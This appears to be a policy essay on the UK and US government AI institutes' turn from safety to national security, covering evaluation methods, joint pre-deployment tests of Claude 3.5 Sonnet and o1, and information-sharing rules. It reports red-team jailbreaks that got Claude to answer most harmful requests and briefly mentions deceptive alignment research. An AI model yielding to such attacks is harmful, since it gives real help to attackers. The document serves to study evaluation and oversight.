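# The national-security turn of government AI institutes and its effect on how far states rely on each other's tests

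## What government AI institutes test and what relying on a foreign result requires

Government AI institutes are public bodies that test advanced AI models and advise their governments on the risks. The United Kingdom opened the first, the AI Safety Institute, in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025 (both are called UK AISI here). The American institute is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and has been the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) since about October 2026. In November 2024, the British and American institutes founded an international group with counterparts from Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South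 Korea and Singapore. The group is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES, or the Network).

Companies release the same model in many countries, but few governments are well placed to test it early. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025) points out that the British and American institutes are unusual in the Network because both have leading AI companies in their own countries. Other governments can test a model after its release or rely on what a foreign government tells them. The question is how far states rely on each other in this way, and whether doing so has become harder since the two leading institutes turned towards national security.

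An institute's result does not usually decide anything by itself. techUK (2024), a British technology trade association, described the UK institute in its first months as an early-warning service that did not regulate AI or certify systems as safe, and that left release decisions to developers.

### How a dangerous-capability evaluation runs

The Network uses "evaluation" to mean a set of tasks that a tester gives to a model. A dangerous-capability evaluation checks whether a model can give someone material help with serious harm, such as a cyberattack or a biological weapon. UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* gives a detailed public account of how such an evaluation is run. The institute wrote it after about a year of work, when it still had "safety" in its name.

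Before a model arrives, analysts trace a route to harm by identifying who the attacker is, what that person cannot do today, and which step a model might make easier. The tasks then have to measure how much the model helps with that step, or with a harmless stand-in for it, because testing directly whether a model can cause mass harm would be dangerous. UK AISI also writes down its methods, its scoring and a draft of the report in advance, which it calls preregistration, partly because the release date may be close by the time testers get the model.

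Next, the developer has to provide the model. Access before release is called pre-deployment access, and its quality varies. If a model refuses a question about pathogens, the refusal is poor evidence about what the model is able to do. It is evidence about the model's safeguards, the technical measures that developers add to block harmful use. UK AISI therefore wants a "helpful only" version, which has not been trained to refuse, as well as the version the public will get. It also wants to be able to switch off safeguards and fine-tune the model, which means training it further on chosen examples.

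The institute uses several kinds of test. Software-graded question sets are quick to run and cover many topics. In agent tests, the model gets tools and works through many steps by itself. A common format is the capture-the-flag exercise, where the model has to find a "flag" hidden in a target computer system. In red teaming, domain experts probe the model by hand. Uplift studies compare people who have the model with people who have only ordinary tools such as internet search.

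These tests differ greatly in how long they take. UK AISI outlined a staged approach in which automated tests take a few days, and the whole process, including the report, takes one to two weeks. Worrying results lead to another one to two weeks of manual work. A big jump in ability leads to full red teaming and perhaps an uplift study, which can take several weeks. UK AISI described this approach as an ideal it was still building, and warned against making strong claims based on automated tests alone.

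Much of the skill in testing a model lies in elicitation, the effort to draw out its best performance. UK AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists techniques such as better prompts, access to a command line or the internet, generating several answers and choosing the best, and a "scaffold", software that lets the model act and revise in a loop. According to research that the institute cites, such techniques can improve performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would. A test that makes little use of them therefore understates the danger, and two competent institutes can report different abilities for the same model without either having made a mistake. Testers can also overstate a model's abilities if they tune their prompts on the same questions they later score. To prevent this, NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*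 (2026) recommends using roughly 70–80% of the questions for tuning and keeping the other 20–30% for the final score.

Another language model often grades open-ended answers using a marking guide written by experts, and human experts' scores are used to calibrate the grader. Interpreting the score requires a comparison (with novices, experts or older models) and a threshold, meaning a level of ability that should trigger some action. In its early account, UK AISI was still working out its thresholds and thought the science too young for tests to certify a system as safe. Other states therefore receive a finding made under particular conditions, not a certificate they can recognise.

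### Four forms of cooperation

One state can share a test's findings with another. The recipient may record them or treat them as a reason to investigate for itself.

Sharing test methods means passing on tasks, software or procedures so that the other side can run its own test. Much of this happens in the open. UK AISI gives away Inspect, its software for running evaluations, and counted more than 240 contributors to the software when it released an "Engineering Playbook" for evaluators in 2026. The Network also shares methods through its guidance, which is meant to make evaluations easier to compare, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The guidance covers only automated tests and leaves out red teaming, uplift studies, most of the special problems of agent tests, and the interpretation of results. The ten members have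 written down common practice for roughly the bottom rung of UK AISI's ladder, but not for the slower tests, which carry more weight on weapons.

Acceptance goes further, because the state acts on a foreign result without repeating the test. A health ministry, for example, would accept a British result if it warned its hospitals about a model's hacking ability based only on the British report. In joint testing, two or more institutes plan, run or interpret the same test together, so each sees at least part of how the result was produced. Cross-border reliance is the broader term for any use a state makes of another state's tests, whether in place of its own or alongside them.

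In the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Mission statement* (2024), the founders planned to share results from domestic evaluations, perhaps hold joint testing exercises, and find common ways of interpreting tests. They qualified nearly every item with "as appropriate" or "where appropriate". They did not offer to formally accept each other's results, so the absence of formal acceptance in 2026 is not a sign of decline.

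### What a recipient has to know

A government that wants to act on someone else's test result needs to know how it was produced. Most of the following list comes from NAAIMES and the Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, part of the Network's 2026 series on good practice. The threshold comes from UK AISI's account.

- The model version, and who was running it. Different providers can serve the same model with materially different abilities.
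- The state of the safeguards: on or off, and what the testers did to get around them.
- The tasks, including what they are supposed to measure and whose misuse they imitate, a beginner's or a specialist's.
- The number of attempts the model had at each task, together with the other elicitation settings.
- The scoring: who or what graded the answers, and how far humans checked the grades.
- The uncertainty around the score.
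- The threshold, if the result comes as "above" or "below" some level of concern.

The number of attempts alone can change a test's headline result. If a model solves a hacking task one time in ten and the attempts are independent, its chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − 0.9^k, or about 65% for ten attempts. An institute could accurately report either 10% or 65% for the same model, and a reader who didn't know the number of attempts could not tell that the two figures are consistent.

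Uncertainty causes similar trouble near a threshold. The Canadian institute gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. Its 95% confidence interval, the range within which scores on similar questions would plausibly fall, runs from 74% to 89%. The Wilson formula, a standard method for proportions, reproduces those figures and gives 79% to 92% for a model with 87 correct answers. The two intervals overlap widely, so the second model may be no better than the first. If a government had set its threshold at 80%, neither score would settle whether the model had crossed it. The interval also accounts only for chance in which questions the testers chose, not for weak elicitation.

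Complete openness would solve this but create other problems. The Canadian AI Safety Institute would keep three things from the public: question sets with weapons or cyberattack content, details of successful jailbreaks (ways around a model's safeguards), and test questions that might end up in developers' training data. It allows for sharing with trusted governments and evaluation networks, and names the Network's members as possible recipients of jailbreak methods. When the questions cannot be shared, the evaluator can still explain how it built and checked them and supply invented examples. *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has a similar scheme with public, trusted-expert and private tiers. Some withholding is therefore ordinary practice for anyone who tests for weapons risks, whatever their remit.

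### "Safety" and "security"

In this field, safety means protection from any harm an AI system may cause, intended or not. Security is narrower and means protection from threats to the state and from crime. A security remit is a mandate centred on security in this sense.

An institute's name is weak evidence of what it tests. Help with a biological weapon is both a safety and a security matter, because the harm is grave and somebody intends it. People usually count bias as a safety matter only, because a model that turns down loan applicants from one ethnic group more often than others does harm without an attacker. The mission text on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page focuses on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons" and does not mention bias. But UK AISI's testing priorities did not name bias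 either when it was a safety institute, although they had a broad heading for effects on individuals and society.

Institutes with a security remit can differ on whether it covers loss of control, a situation in which people can no longer reliably direct or stop an AI system. Such a system could threaten a state as much as any foreign agent could, even with no human enemy behind it. UK AISI lists autonomous systems alongside cyber and criminal misuse among its main risk domains. The OECD's policy database, in *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (2026), also lists research on deceptive alignment, where a model behaves well under observation while pursuing other ends. The entry gives the wrong month for the British renaming, so its wording deserves some caution. NIST does not name loss of control in the American mission text, though the words "such as" leave room for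 it.

### Classification and releasability

Classification is the legal system a government uses to restrict who may read its information. In the United States, *Executive Order 13526* (2009) sets the basic rules. An authorised official may classify information only if the government owns, produces or controls it, it belongs to one of eight categories, and its disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security. Test results on dangerous capabilities can fit several of these categories, including the development or use of weapons of mass destruction and the vulnerabilities or capabilities of systems relating to national security. A separate law covers nuclear information. The level of classification depends on the expected damage: Confidential for damage, Secret for serious damage, and Top Secret for exceptionally grave damage.

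To read classified information, a person needs a clearance (an official finding that they are eligible for access), a signed nondisclosure agreement and a "need to know" that particular information. Need to know can also limit access outside classified work. When it was still a safety institute, UK AISI divided its staff into named groups with separate access and gave code names to AI companies and testing exercises, partly to protect commercially sensitive information.

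Anyone who summarises a classified finding has to carry its markings into the summary, so one classified result can restrict every later report that draws on it. The White House order also limits classification. Officials should not classify information when they have significant doubt about the need, and they may not do so to restrain competition. If only a small part of a document is classified, they should put that part in a separate annex if practicable. An agency could in principle give a foreign institute most of a test report and withhold a few pages. Whether the institute could accept the result on that basis depends on which items from its list are in the withheld pages.

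Releasability is the rule attached to classified information that determines which foreign governments may receive it. A British official therefore needs more than a clearance to see American classified information. The agency that produced the information, called the originator, has considerable control over its release. Another American agency with a copy may pass it abroad if the originator consents, or if a statute, a directive or the President provides for it.

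Short markings record the decision, and *Application of Dissemination Controls*, guidance from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), defines the main ones for intelligence information. NOFORN, "not releasable to foreign nationals", bars release in any form to foreign governments and international organisations unless the originator agrees. REL TO, "authorized for release to", allows release to the parties it lists, and to other foreign recipients only if the originator agrees. The DCSA, the Pentagon's security agency, gives the example "REL TO USA, FVEY", where FVEY stands for the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. DISPLAY ONLY lets a foreign official see the material but not keep a copy, which would make it hard to check a test result later.

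The originator can also add a control called ORCON to a REL TO marking, which bars the recipient from passing the information on without permission. Britain could then read a test result but not share it with Japan unless the originator agreed. Even without ORCON, a Five Eyes marking covers only three of America's nine partners in the Network (Australia, Canada and the United Kingdom) and leaves out the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea and Singapore.

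None of this applies automatically to an institute's work. NIST gives CAISI the lead on "unclassified evaluations", and a civilian test result is not intelligence just because it concerns weapons. However, some unclassified material can carry NOFORN. The US Defense Department's *Not Releasable to Foreign Nationals (NOFORN)* advises staff to consider REL TO first to help sharing.

The claim to be tested is that a security remit leads institutes to share fewer findings and methods, accept fewer of each other's results, and do less joint testing. The remit would move an institute towards subjects that governments classify and agencies that control onward release, so the details a foreign recipient needs would be the first to be withheld. If that is right, the loss should be heaviest for weapons-relevant findings (those on chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or offensive cyber capability)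 and lighter among the Five Eyes than in the rest of the Network. Sharing might instead have narrowed because models became more dangerous, which would make results more sensitive under any remit, or because developers control access and guard their commercial secrets. Rivalry over regulation and markets could also explain it, since CAISI's mission includes guarding against "burdensome" foreign rules on American technology. Or the science of testing may never have been mature enough for one state to act on another's result.

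## How the UK and US institutes worked together before the renamings, 2023 to 2024

Both institutes date from the AI Safety Summit that Britain hosted at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. The British institute grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, a government team then about four months old. In *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update*, the technology secretary, Donelan (2023), wrote that the institute's mission was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity". *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 2*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that Vice President Kamala Harris announced the American institute on 1 November.

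The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists ten countries, the European Union and ten companies as participants in the summit's session on testing. The UK government announced afterwards that the governments shared an ambition to pass evaluation results to other countries "where relevant" and to work towards shared standards "in due course", but the governments did not commit to acting on the results they received.

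The British institute started work first, and it tested an unreleased American model before the American institute had an access agreement with the model's developer. It had about two dozen researchers by February 2024, according to UK AISI's *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024), and UK AISI reported the same month that it had begun testing models before their release. The American institute secured its own access in August 2024, through agreements with the American developers Anthropic and OpenAI. In TechRepublic's *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark said UK AISI had tested the company's Claude 3.5 Sonnet model before its release in June.

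### The memorandum and the Seoul Statement

Donelan and the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, signed a memorandum of understanding on 1 April 2024. As summarised in the UK government's *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024), the institutes intended to develop a shared approach to evaluations, including methods, infrastructure and processes. They also intended to do technical research together and hold at least one joint testing exercise on a publicly accessible model.

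The commitments on people and information were looser. The institutes would "explore" personnel exchanges, although the US Department of Commerce's *U.S. and UK Announce Partnership on Science of AI Safety* presented exchanges as one way they would build shared capabilities. They would share information across the full range of their activities, but only in accordance with national laws, regulations and contracts. Contracts mattered because developers supplied the models. An institute that had promised a company confidentiality might not be able to pass on what it learned to even its closest partner, whether or not the information was classified.

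The summary of the agreement's key elements does not mention either institute accepting the other's test results. The full text might, but formal recognition of foreign tests would have been the most consequential part of the agreement, and it would be odd to leave it out of such a summary.

Seven weeks later, on 21 May 2024, the same ten countries and the European Union adopted the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024). They said they would "endeavour" to make their technical methods complementary and interoperable, so that one country could use another's tools and findings. Possible steps included sharing information about models' capabilities and risks, exchanging or jointly creating evaluations and data sets, and monitoring incidents. The governments qualified the sharing of information and evaluations with "as appropriate"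 or "where appropriate", as they would again when they founded the Network that November. They also wanted to promote "appropriate research security practices". Interoperability is a weaker aim than acceptance, because institutes can use compatible methods and still insist on running their own tests.

### Two tests of unreleased models

In late 2024 the institutes went beyond the memorandum's minimum of one exercise on a public model by testing two models before their release: an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released on 22 October, and OpenAI's o1, released on 5 December. Each time they gave the developer their initial findings before the release and published a technical report after it, 28 days later for Claude and 13 for o1. According to NIST, they also tested Meta's openly available Llama 3.1 405B with Singapore that autumn.

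The Claude report by US AISI and UK AISI (2024) covers biology, cyber capabilities, software and AI development, and safeguards. (US AISI was the American institute's abbreviation at the time.) The o1 report by US AISI and UK AISI (2024) leaves out safeguards, and the version of o1 the institutes received lacked some of the safeguards OpenAI planned for the public release. For both reports, the institutes first ran trial versions of the evaluations on a separate set of tasks, fixed problems with the prompts and software, and then ran the full evaluations.

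The two institutes mostly divided the work by test. To test cyber capabilities, the American institute used Cybench, a public set of 40 capture-the-flag challenges from professional-level competitions. The British institute used 47 challenges it chose itself, 32 of them private, and had experts rate their difficulty on a scale of attacker skill. A "technical non-expert" on this scale is someone like a software engineer with little or no security knowledge, while a "cybersecurity apprentice" has one to three years of professional experience. The scale runs up to a well-resourced nation state, but no challenge exceeded the level of an individual expert.

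To test software skills, the American institute used MLAgentBench, in which a model has to improve another machine-learning model. A score of 0% means no improvement, and 100% means matching the best human result. The British institute used its own collection of software and general reasoning tasks, just over half of them adapted from METR, a non-profit evaluator. The table gives the main scores from the two reports, each beside the best score among the older models that the same institute tested. In the cyber rows, a challenge counts as solved if the model succeeded at least once in ten attempts.

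| Test | Institute | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Best comparison model | o1 | Best comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | US | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
| Cyber tasks, non-expert level | UK | 90% | 82% | 79% | 90% |
| Cyber tasks, apprentice level | UK | 36% | 29% | 36% | 46% |
| MLAgentBench | US | 57% | 48% | 48% | 49% |
| Software engineering | UK | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
| General reasoning | UK | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

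These scores are now out of date. The *o1* page of Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI models, lists o1 as first of 86 models at its release and 117th of 240 in a 2026 count. The two tests still provide a detailed record of what the institutes could do together and of how much a reader had to know to use the results.

Neither model performed very differently from models already on sale. Claude's Cybench score differed from the best comparison model's by less than the measurement error. o1 solved every Cybench challenge that any comparison model solved, plus three cryptography challenges that none of them did. No model in either exercise solved a challenge that had taken the fastest human team more than 75 minutes.

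Cybench also shows why a recipient needs the results for each task. Claude succeeded in 26.5% of single attempts. If every challenge had been equally hard, it would have solved about 95% of them within ten independent attempts (1 − 0.735^10). It actually solved 32.5%, because it solved some challenges nearly every time and never solved 27 of the 40. A model that reliably does a few easy tasks and one that occasionally does almost any task could have the same average success rate, but they pose different problems for a defender.

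The British testers followed up the automated tests by hand, giving Claude hints on tasks it had failed or stepping in when it got stuck. On one task with three vulnerabilities, Claude consistently found two but could not exploit the cryptographic one even with extra hints. The British institute did not have enough time to estimate the upper limit of o1's cyber abilities. The version of o1 they tested also had trouble calling tools and formatting its output, so both institutes had to adapt their software.

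Only the American institute published results for biology. It used five of the eight question sets in LAB-Bench, a public multiple-choice benchmark of practical research tasks, and compared the models with PhD-level experts. Claude was significantly weaker than the experts on cloning, laboratory protocols and scientific figures, and about equal to them on tables. With software tools for handling sequences, it slightly outperformed them on questions about DNA and proteins. o1 matched the experts on tables and appeared weaker on the other four sets, but it reached expert level on cloning when the testers took the most frequent of 20 answers. When they made some of the sequence questions open-ended, most models' scores fell, which suggests that the answer options had helped the models.

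Safeguards were the one area where the two institutes clearly checked the same thing. Both tried to get Claude to answer malicious requests, and both used questions from HarmBench, a public collection. The American testers used publicly available jailbreaks and got the model to comply with most of the harmful requests in every category they tried. The British testers reused, unchanged, an attack they had tuned on the previous version of Claude, and got compliant answers to 77.8% of their HarmBench questions at the first attempt and 97.8% within five. UK AISI concluded that the safeguards would not reliably stop a determined person. The two results together are better evidence than either alone, because the teams used different attacks and reached much the same conclusion.

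### The same model scored differently a month later

The same institutes tested the upgraded Claude twice, as the subject of the November report and as a comparison model in the December report. Between the two, its score rose from 36% to 46% on the British apprentice-level cyber tasks and fell from 57% to 49% on MLAgentBench.

The institutes do not explain either change, but their reports contain details that may help explain them. The British institute counted 14 apprentice-level tasks in November and 13 in December. Five out of 14 is 36% and six out of 13 is 46%, so one more success and one fewer task would be enough to produce the change. The American institute gave models five attempts of up to 60 messages in November and ten attempts of up to 100 messages in December. It also reported eight tasks instead of nine, but this cannot explain the fall, because Claude's November average without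 the ninth task would have been 58%. The standard errors on both scores are 6 to 7 percentage points, so chance may account for much of the difference.

The reports also contain inconsistencies. The summary of the o1 report gives the model's apprentice-level score as 46%, the same as Claude's. The results section gives 36%, as does NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*, so 36% is probably right, and the table above uses it. In the Claude report, the best comparison score on MLAgentBench is 48% in the summary and 46% in the detailed results. Such errors are understandable in work done under a deadline, but a foreign official with only the o1 summary would have thought o1 matched Claude at apprentice-level hacking, when the detailed results put it ten percentage points behind.

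### What the institutes withheld

In both reports, UK AISI took part in the biology assessment but stated that it was "not publishing its findings in this domain at this time". It gave no reason, though a plausible one is the policy it had adopted by February 2024. According to techUK's summary of that policy, the institute would keep details of its methods confidential to prevent manipulation, and would publish selected results with restrictions on proprietary, sensitive or national-security information. Neither report confirms that this policy was the reason.

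The US institute could publish its biology results partly because of what it had chosen to test. In the Claude report, it describes its evaluations as covering only practical research tasks, not knowledge of biological weapons. Readers therefore saw results on fairly harmless proxy tasks from the US institute and no biology results from the UK institute. It is not known whether the UK institute shared its findings privately with the US institute, but it quite possibly did, since the two worked together on interpreting results.

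The British institute also withheld most of its own cyber challenges and a set of 115 questions about criminal activity, and it identified its jailbreaks only by labels such as "Known Attack #1". It probably did this for the usual reasons, to keep test questions out of training data and jailbreaks away from attackers.

### Joint work without acceptance

The institutes called both exercises joint, which is fair if joint testing includes interpreting results together. They worked together "to inform and improve methodology and interpretation of findings". They also shared methods. The American institute ran Cybench and MLAgentBench on Inspect, the British evaluation software, and related the Cybench challenges to the British classification of cyber skills.

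Each institute ran its own tests and signed its own findings. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* calls the tests "separate but complementary". A 2024 report by the regulatory news service MLex, *US and UK AI Safety Institutes' first 'joint' test results*, put "joint" in quotation marks and described the testing as parallel. HarmBench was the only question set that both institutes used, and they attacked the model in different ways.

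More importantly, neither institute made a finding on whether a model such as Claude was safe, so there was none for the other country's government to adopt. Both reports carry a disclaimer that readers should not take the results to indicate whether a model is safe or appropriate for release. The institutes called their findings preliminary and their assessment partial. On safeguards, they added that what counts as a harmful request is often subjective and that approaches differ between jurisdictions, including the UK and the US.

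No public document from 2023 or 2024 shows either government acting on the other's result without a test of its own. UK AISI posted the summaries, including the American biology results, on its own site, and British officials may well have treated those results as reliable without formally accepting them. But they would have been relying on them alongside UK AISI's own tests, since the institute had also assessed biology. OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (2024) mentions that both institutes had evaluated the model but leaves out their findings.

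By the end of 2024, Britain and the United States had parallel access to the same unreleased models, some common software, regular discussion of methods and results, and a jointly published report. Any later decline can be measured against these. The two countries had never had mutual recognition, so its absence after 2024 would not be a decline.

### Security under the name of safety

National security was part of the work from the beginning. At Bletchley, governments and companies agreed to test models against "critical national security, safety and societal risks" (UK government, *AI Safety Summit 2023*, 2023). The British institute inherited an advisory board with members from fields ranging "from national security to computer science" (UK government, *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*). When she signed the memorandum, Raimondo spoke of risks "to our national security or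 to our broader society" (*US, UK Pledge AI Safety Collaboration in a Newly-Signed Memorandum of Understanding*).

The tests are stronger evidence than the speeches that both institutes worked on national security before they were renamed. UK AISI listed misuse among its priorities in February 2024. In the joint exercises it tested for offensive cyber skills, assessed biological capabilities, and tried to extract answers about chemical and biological weapons from Claude. The Home Office, the British interior ministry, suggested new questions and changes to existing ones for the set on criminal activity. In the US, experts from the National Security Agency (NSA), the signals-intelligence agency, and from the federal cybersecurity agency reviewed transcripts of o1's hacking attempts. The Department of Homeland Security helped with the biology testing. In November 2024 the American institute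 also gained an interagency taskforce for national-security testing.

The safety remit was broader than the joint tests. UK AISI hired Chris Summerfield, an Oxford neuroscientist, to lead its research on societal impacts, but neither joint report has a section on bias or discrimination. The two institutes' joint tests of unreleased models mostly covered subjects that a security institute would also have chosen, and UK AISI was already withholding its biology results while it had "safety" in its name.

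## The two renamings of 2025 and what they changed

Britain and the United States took "safety" out of their institutes' names less than four months apart in 2025. Both institutes already did security work. The British change mostly relabelled what the institute was already doing, although the government also dropped some subjects from its remit. The American announcement went further because it gave the institute a new purpose.

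### A refusal in Paris and a speech in Munich

In February 2025, at the AI Action Summit in Paris, Britain and the United States refused to sign a declaration calling for an "open", "inclusive" and "ethical" approach to AI. Sixty nations endorsed it, including France, China and India, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK's AI Safety Institute Rebrands Amid Government Strategy Shift*. The US vice president, JD Vance, told the summit that the future of AI would not be "won by hand-wringing about safety" (Axios, 2025).

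The British government gave different reasons for its refusal. In the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*, a spokesperson said the declaration lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not do enough to address "harder questions around national security". Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, found it hard to pinpoint what the government disagreed with. Twycross (2025), a minister in the House of Lords, repeated these reasons in July and pointed out that Britain had signed the summit's agreements on sustainability and cybersecurity. Britain still took part in international work on AI, but it had made national security a condition of its support.

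Three days after the summit, on 14 February, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, announced the new name at the Munich Security Conference, an annual meeting on defence and foreign policy.

### What the British government changed

Kyle and his department explained the decision four times in ten days. On 14 February he gave the speech *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, and the government issued the press release *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*. On 24 February he made a written statement to Parliament, *AI Security Institute* (2025), and wrote to Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons science committee (Kyle, 2025). Each time they named the same threats: chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse.

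The new name came with two new arrangements. UK AISI would work with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), the Ministry of Defence's science organisation, to assess "dual-use" scientific capabilities, which serve both ordinary research and weapons. A new criminal misuse team would work with the Home Office on subjects including AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. Both arrangements built on existing work. The Home Office had already helped with the questions on criminal activity in the joint tests of 2024. Kyle told his Munich audience that UK AISI "will collaborate" with Dstl, but ten days later he described the collaboration to Onwurah in the present tense.

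The clearest cut was to UK AISI's work on bias. Its founding paper, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), listed "biased outputs and reasoning" and "systemic discrimination" among the subjects of early evaluations. The institute's later testing priorities did not mention bias, and in February 2025 the government announced that it would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". Kyle told Onwurah that his department would deal with bias in other ways, such as the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports ways of reducing discrimination by AI systems.

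The founding paper had not listed free speech among its evaluation priorities, so Kyle was ruling out work the institute had not planned to do. He may have had American critics in mind, some of whom saw AI safety work as censorship.

The institute's remit still included loss of control. Kyle said in Munich that its scientists wanted to understand how AI could "undermine human control", and that losing control of advanced AI would be "catastrophic".

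The criterion for receiving Britain's test results also changed, from whether a country would use the model to whether it was an ally of Britain. This change received less attention, although it directly concerns other states. In the founding paper, DSIT had promised to share evaluation results with countries "where advanced AI models will be deployed", provided this could be done safely and appropriately, and had listed the public among those who would receive findings. In Munich, Kyle said of UK AISI's tests of models from any country, "While we can't discuss these results publicly, we will share them with our allies."

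Kyle did not say who the allies were. If he meant only NATO members, the word would exclude Australia, Japan, Kenya, Singapore and South Korea, which make up half of the Network. He may well have meant it more loosely.

Kyle also said in the speech that AI models had shown "PhD-level performance" on chemistry and biology questions for the first time the year before, and that UK AISI had found ways around the safeguards of every model it tested. He did not name the models or the question sets, or say how the testers had drawn out the models' abilities. Another government could treat his remarks as a warning, but could hardly base a decision about a particular model on them.

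### The British critics and the government's reply

Birtwistle was "deeply concerned" that the government had explicitly cut bias from the institute's scope. Say's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute* quotes him at length. Birtwistle accepted that governments must deal with national security risks, but argued that people still needed protection from AI's effects on inequality, jobs and the environment. He cited the 2025 International AI Safety Report, a scientific review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, for its finding that AI systems can amplify social and political biases. Kyle cited the same report in Munich for the danger of losing control of AI. The two men disagreed about which of the report's risks the institute should cover.

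Birtwistle could also point to a promise that Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, made when the institute opened. Sunak said it would explore all the risks, from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme, according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*.

The AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the AI industry, worried about the quality of the security work. Khlaaf, its chief AI scientist, took the partnership with Dstl as a sign that the government was turning to advanced AI in defence. She warned that such systems have cyber vulnerabilities and that adversaries can extract sensitive training data from them. She said "piecemeal or superficial scrutiny" could lead to unsafe systems being declared safe. She wanted independent evaluation, insulated from industry partnerships.

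Her concern had some basis. In its press release on the renaming, the government also announced an agreement with Anthropic, whose models UK AISI tests, to explore how AI could improve public services. A separate government unit had negotiated the agreement, which reduces the conflict of interest but does not remove it.

Others thought the government had kept too much of the old institute, or had enlarged it. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that favours faster adoption of AI, would have preferred an "AI Solutions Institute", according to Bhatti, in *UK AISI Rebrand Highlights a Missed Chance to Champion Global AI Solutions*. MLex's *UK changes AI ‘Safety’ to ‘Security’ Institute with new cybercrime, CSAM remit* (2025) describes the role as "broadened", because of the new work on crime. (CSAM stands for child sexual abuse material.)

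Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, replied that its focus "from the start has been on security". Kyle made a similar claim in his statement to Parliament, and said in the press release that the institute's work "won't change". The joint tests of 2024 support them, since neither report had a section on bias. The founding paper only partly supports them, because it put "both AI safety and security" in scope and made societal impacts one of four evaluation priorities. Hogarth's account fits most of what the institute had tested, but Birtwistle was right about what the government had said it would cover. The renaming brought the institute's remit closer to the work it was already doing, and made it harder for the institute to take up bias later.

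It is less clear how far Britain was following Washington. Opinio Juris' *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025) presents the change as alignment with new American priorities, and the timing fits, since it came soon after Vance's speech and the shared refusal in Paris. Kyle may have wanted to please Washington, but he did not copy an American model. Britain renamed its institute first, and American officials were still considering a name with "safety" in it at the end of May. Kyle also kept loss of control among the institute's subjects, which the Americans would not name.

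### The American statement

The American institute nearly closed before it was renamed. President Trump rescinded his predecessor's executive order on AI safety soon after he returned to office, but this did not abolish the institute. In February 2025, after press reports that the administration was targeting NIST, Meyer (2025) thought the institute was "effectively done for" in *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration’s reported targeting of standards agency*.

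At the end of May, the administration was planning to rename the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Safety and Leadership, according to Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025). A source who had seen an early draft of the press release told Axios that the institute would keep largely the same responsibilities, including international engagement. On 3 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced a different name, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

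The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) gives CAISI six groups of tasks. Much of this work would have suited the old institute. CAISI was to write guidelines, help industry develop voluntary standards, make voluntary agreements with developers, and lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security. It would work with the departments of defence, energy and homeland security and the intelligence agencies, as the interagency taskforce of November 2024 had begun to do.

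In these evaluations, CAISI would focus on "demonstrable risks", such as those in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. That wording gives priority to dangers that testers can show in current models over those that experts expect in later ones. Kyle, by contrast, had said in Munich that Britain also had to prepare for the risks of "tomorrow, too, and the day after that".

Other tasks had more to do with competition between states. CAISI was to assess the capabilities of "adversary AI systems", the adoption of foreign systems, and "the state of international AI competition". It was to look for security flaws in adversaries' systems, including backdoors, which are hidden ways for an outsider to gain access or change how a system behaves. It was also to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments" and help secure American "dominance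 of international AI standards".

Lutnick's own explanation was mostly about regulation. He complained that "censorship and regulations" had been imposed "under the guise of national security", then promised that American systems would meet "our national security standards". He rejected restrictions on American companies but kept the security testing.

The previous administration also wanted influence over the rules on AI. When the U.S. Department of Commerce released the institute's strategic vision in May 2024, it wanted "societies that uphold human rights, safety, and trust" to write them, but it planned to pursue this "in concert with our partners around the world". Lutnick's statement does not mention allies, joint testing or the Network. It uses the word "foreign" three times, to describe AI systems, malign influence and governments that regulate American technology.

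This omission did not end any agreement, and CAISI could still work with UK AISI or any other institute. A press release for an American audience may also leave out much routine cooperation. But the statement gave CAISI an explicit duty to resist foreign regulation and no explicit duty to help other governments understand a model.

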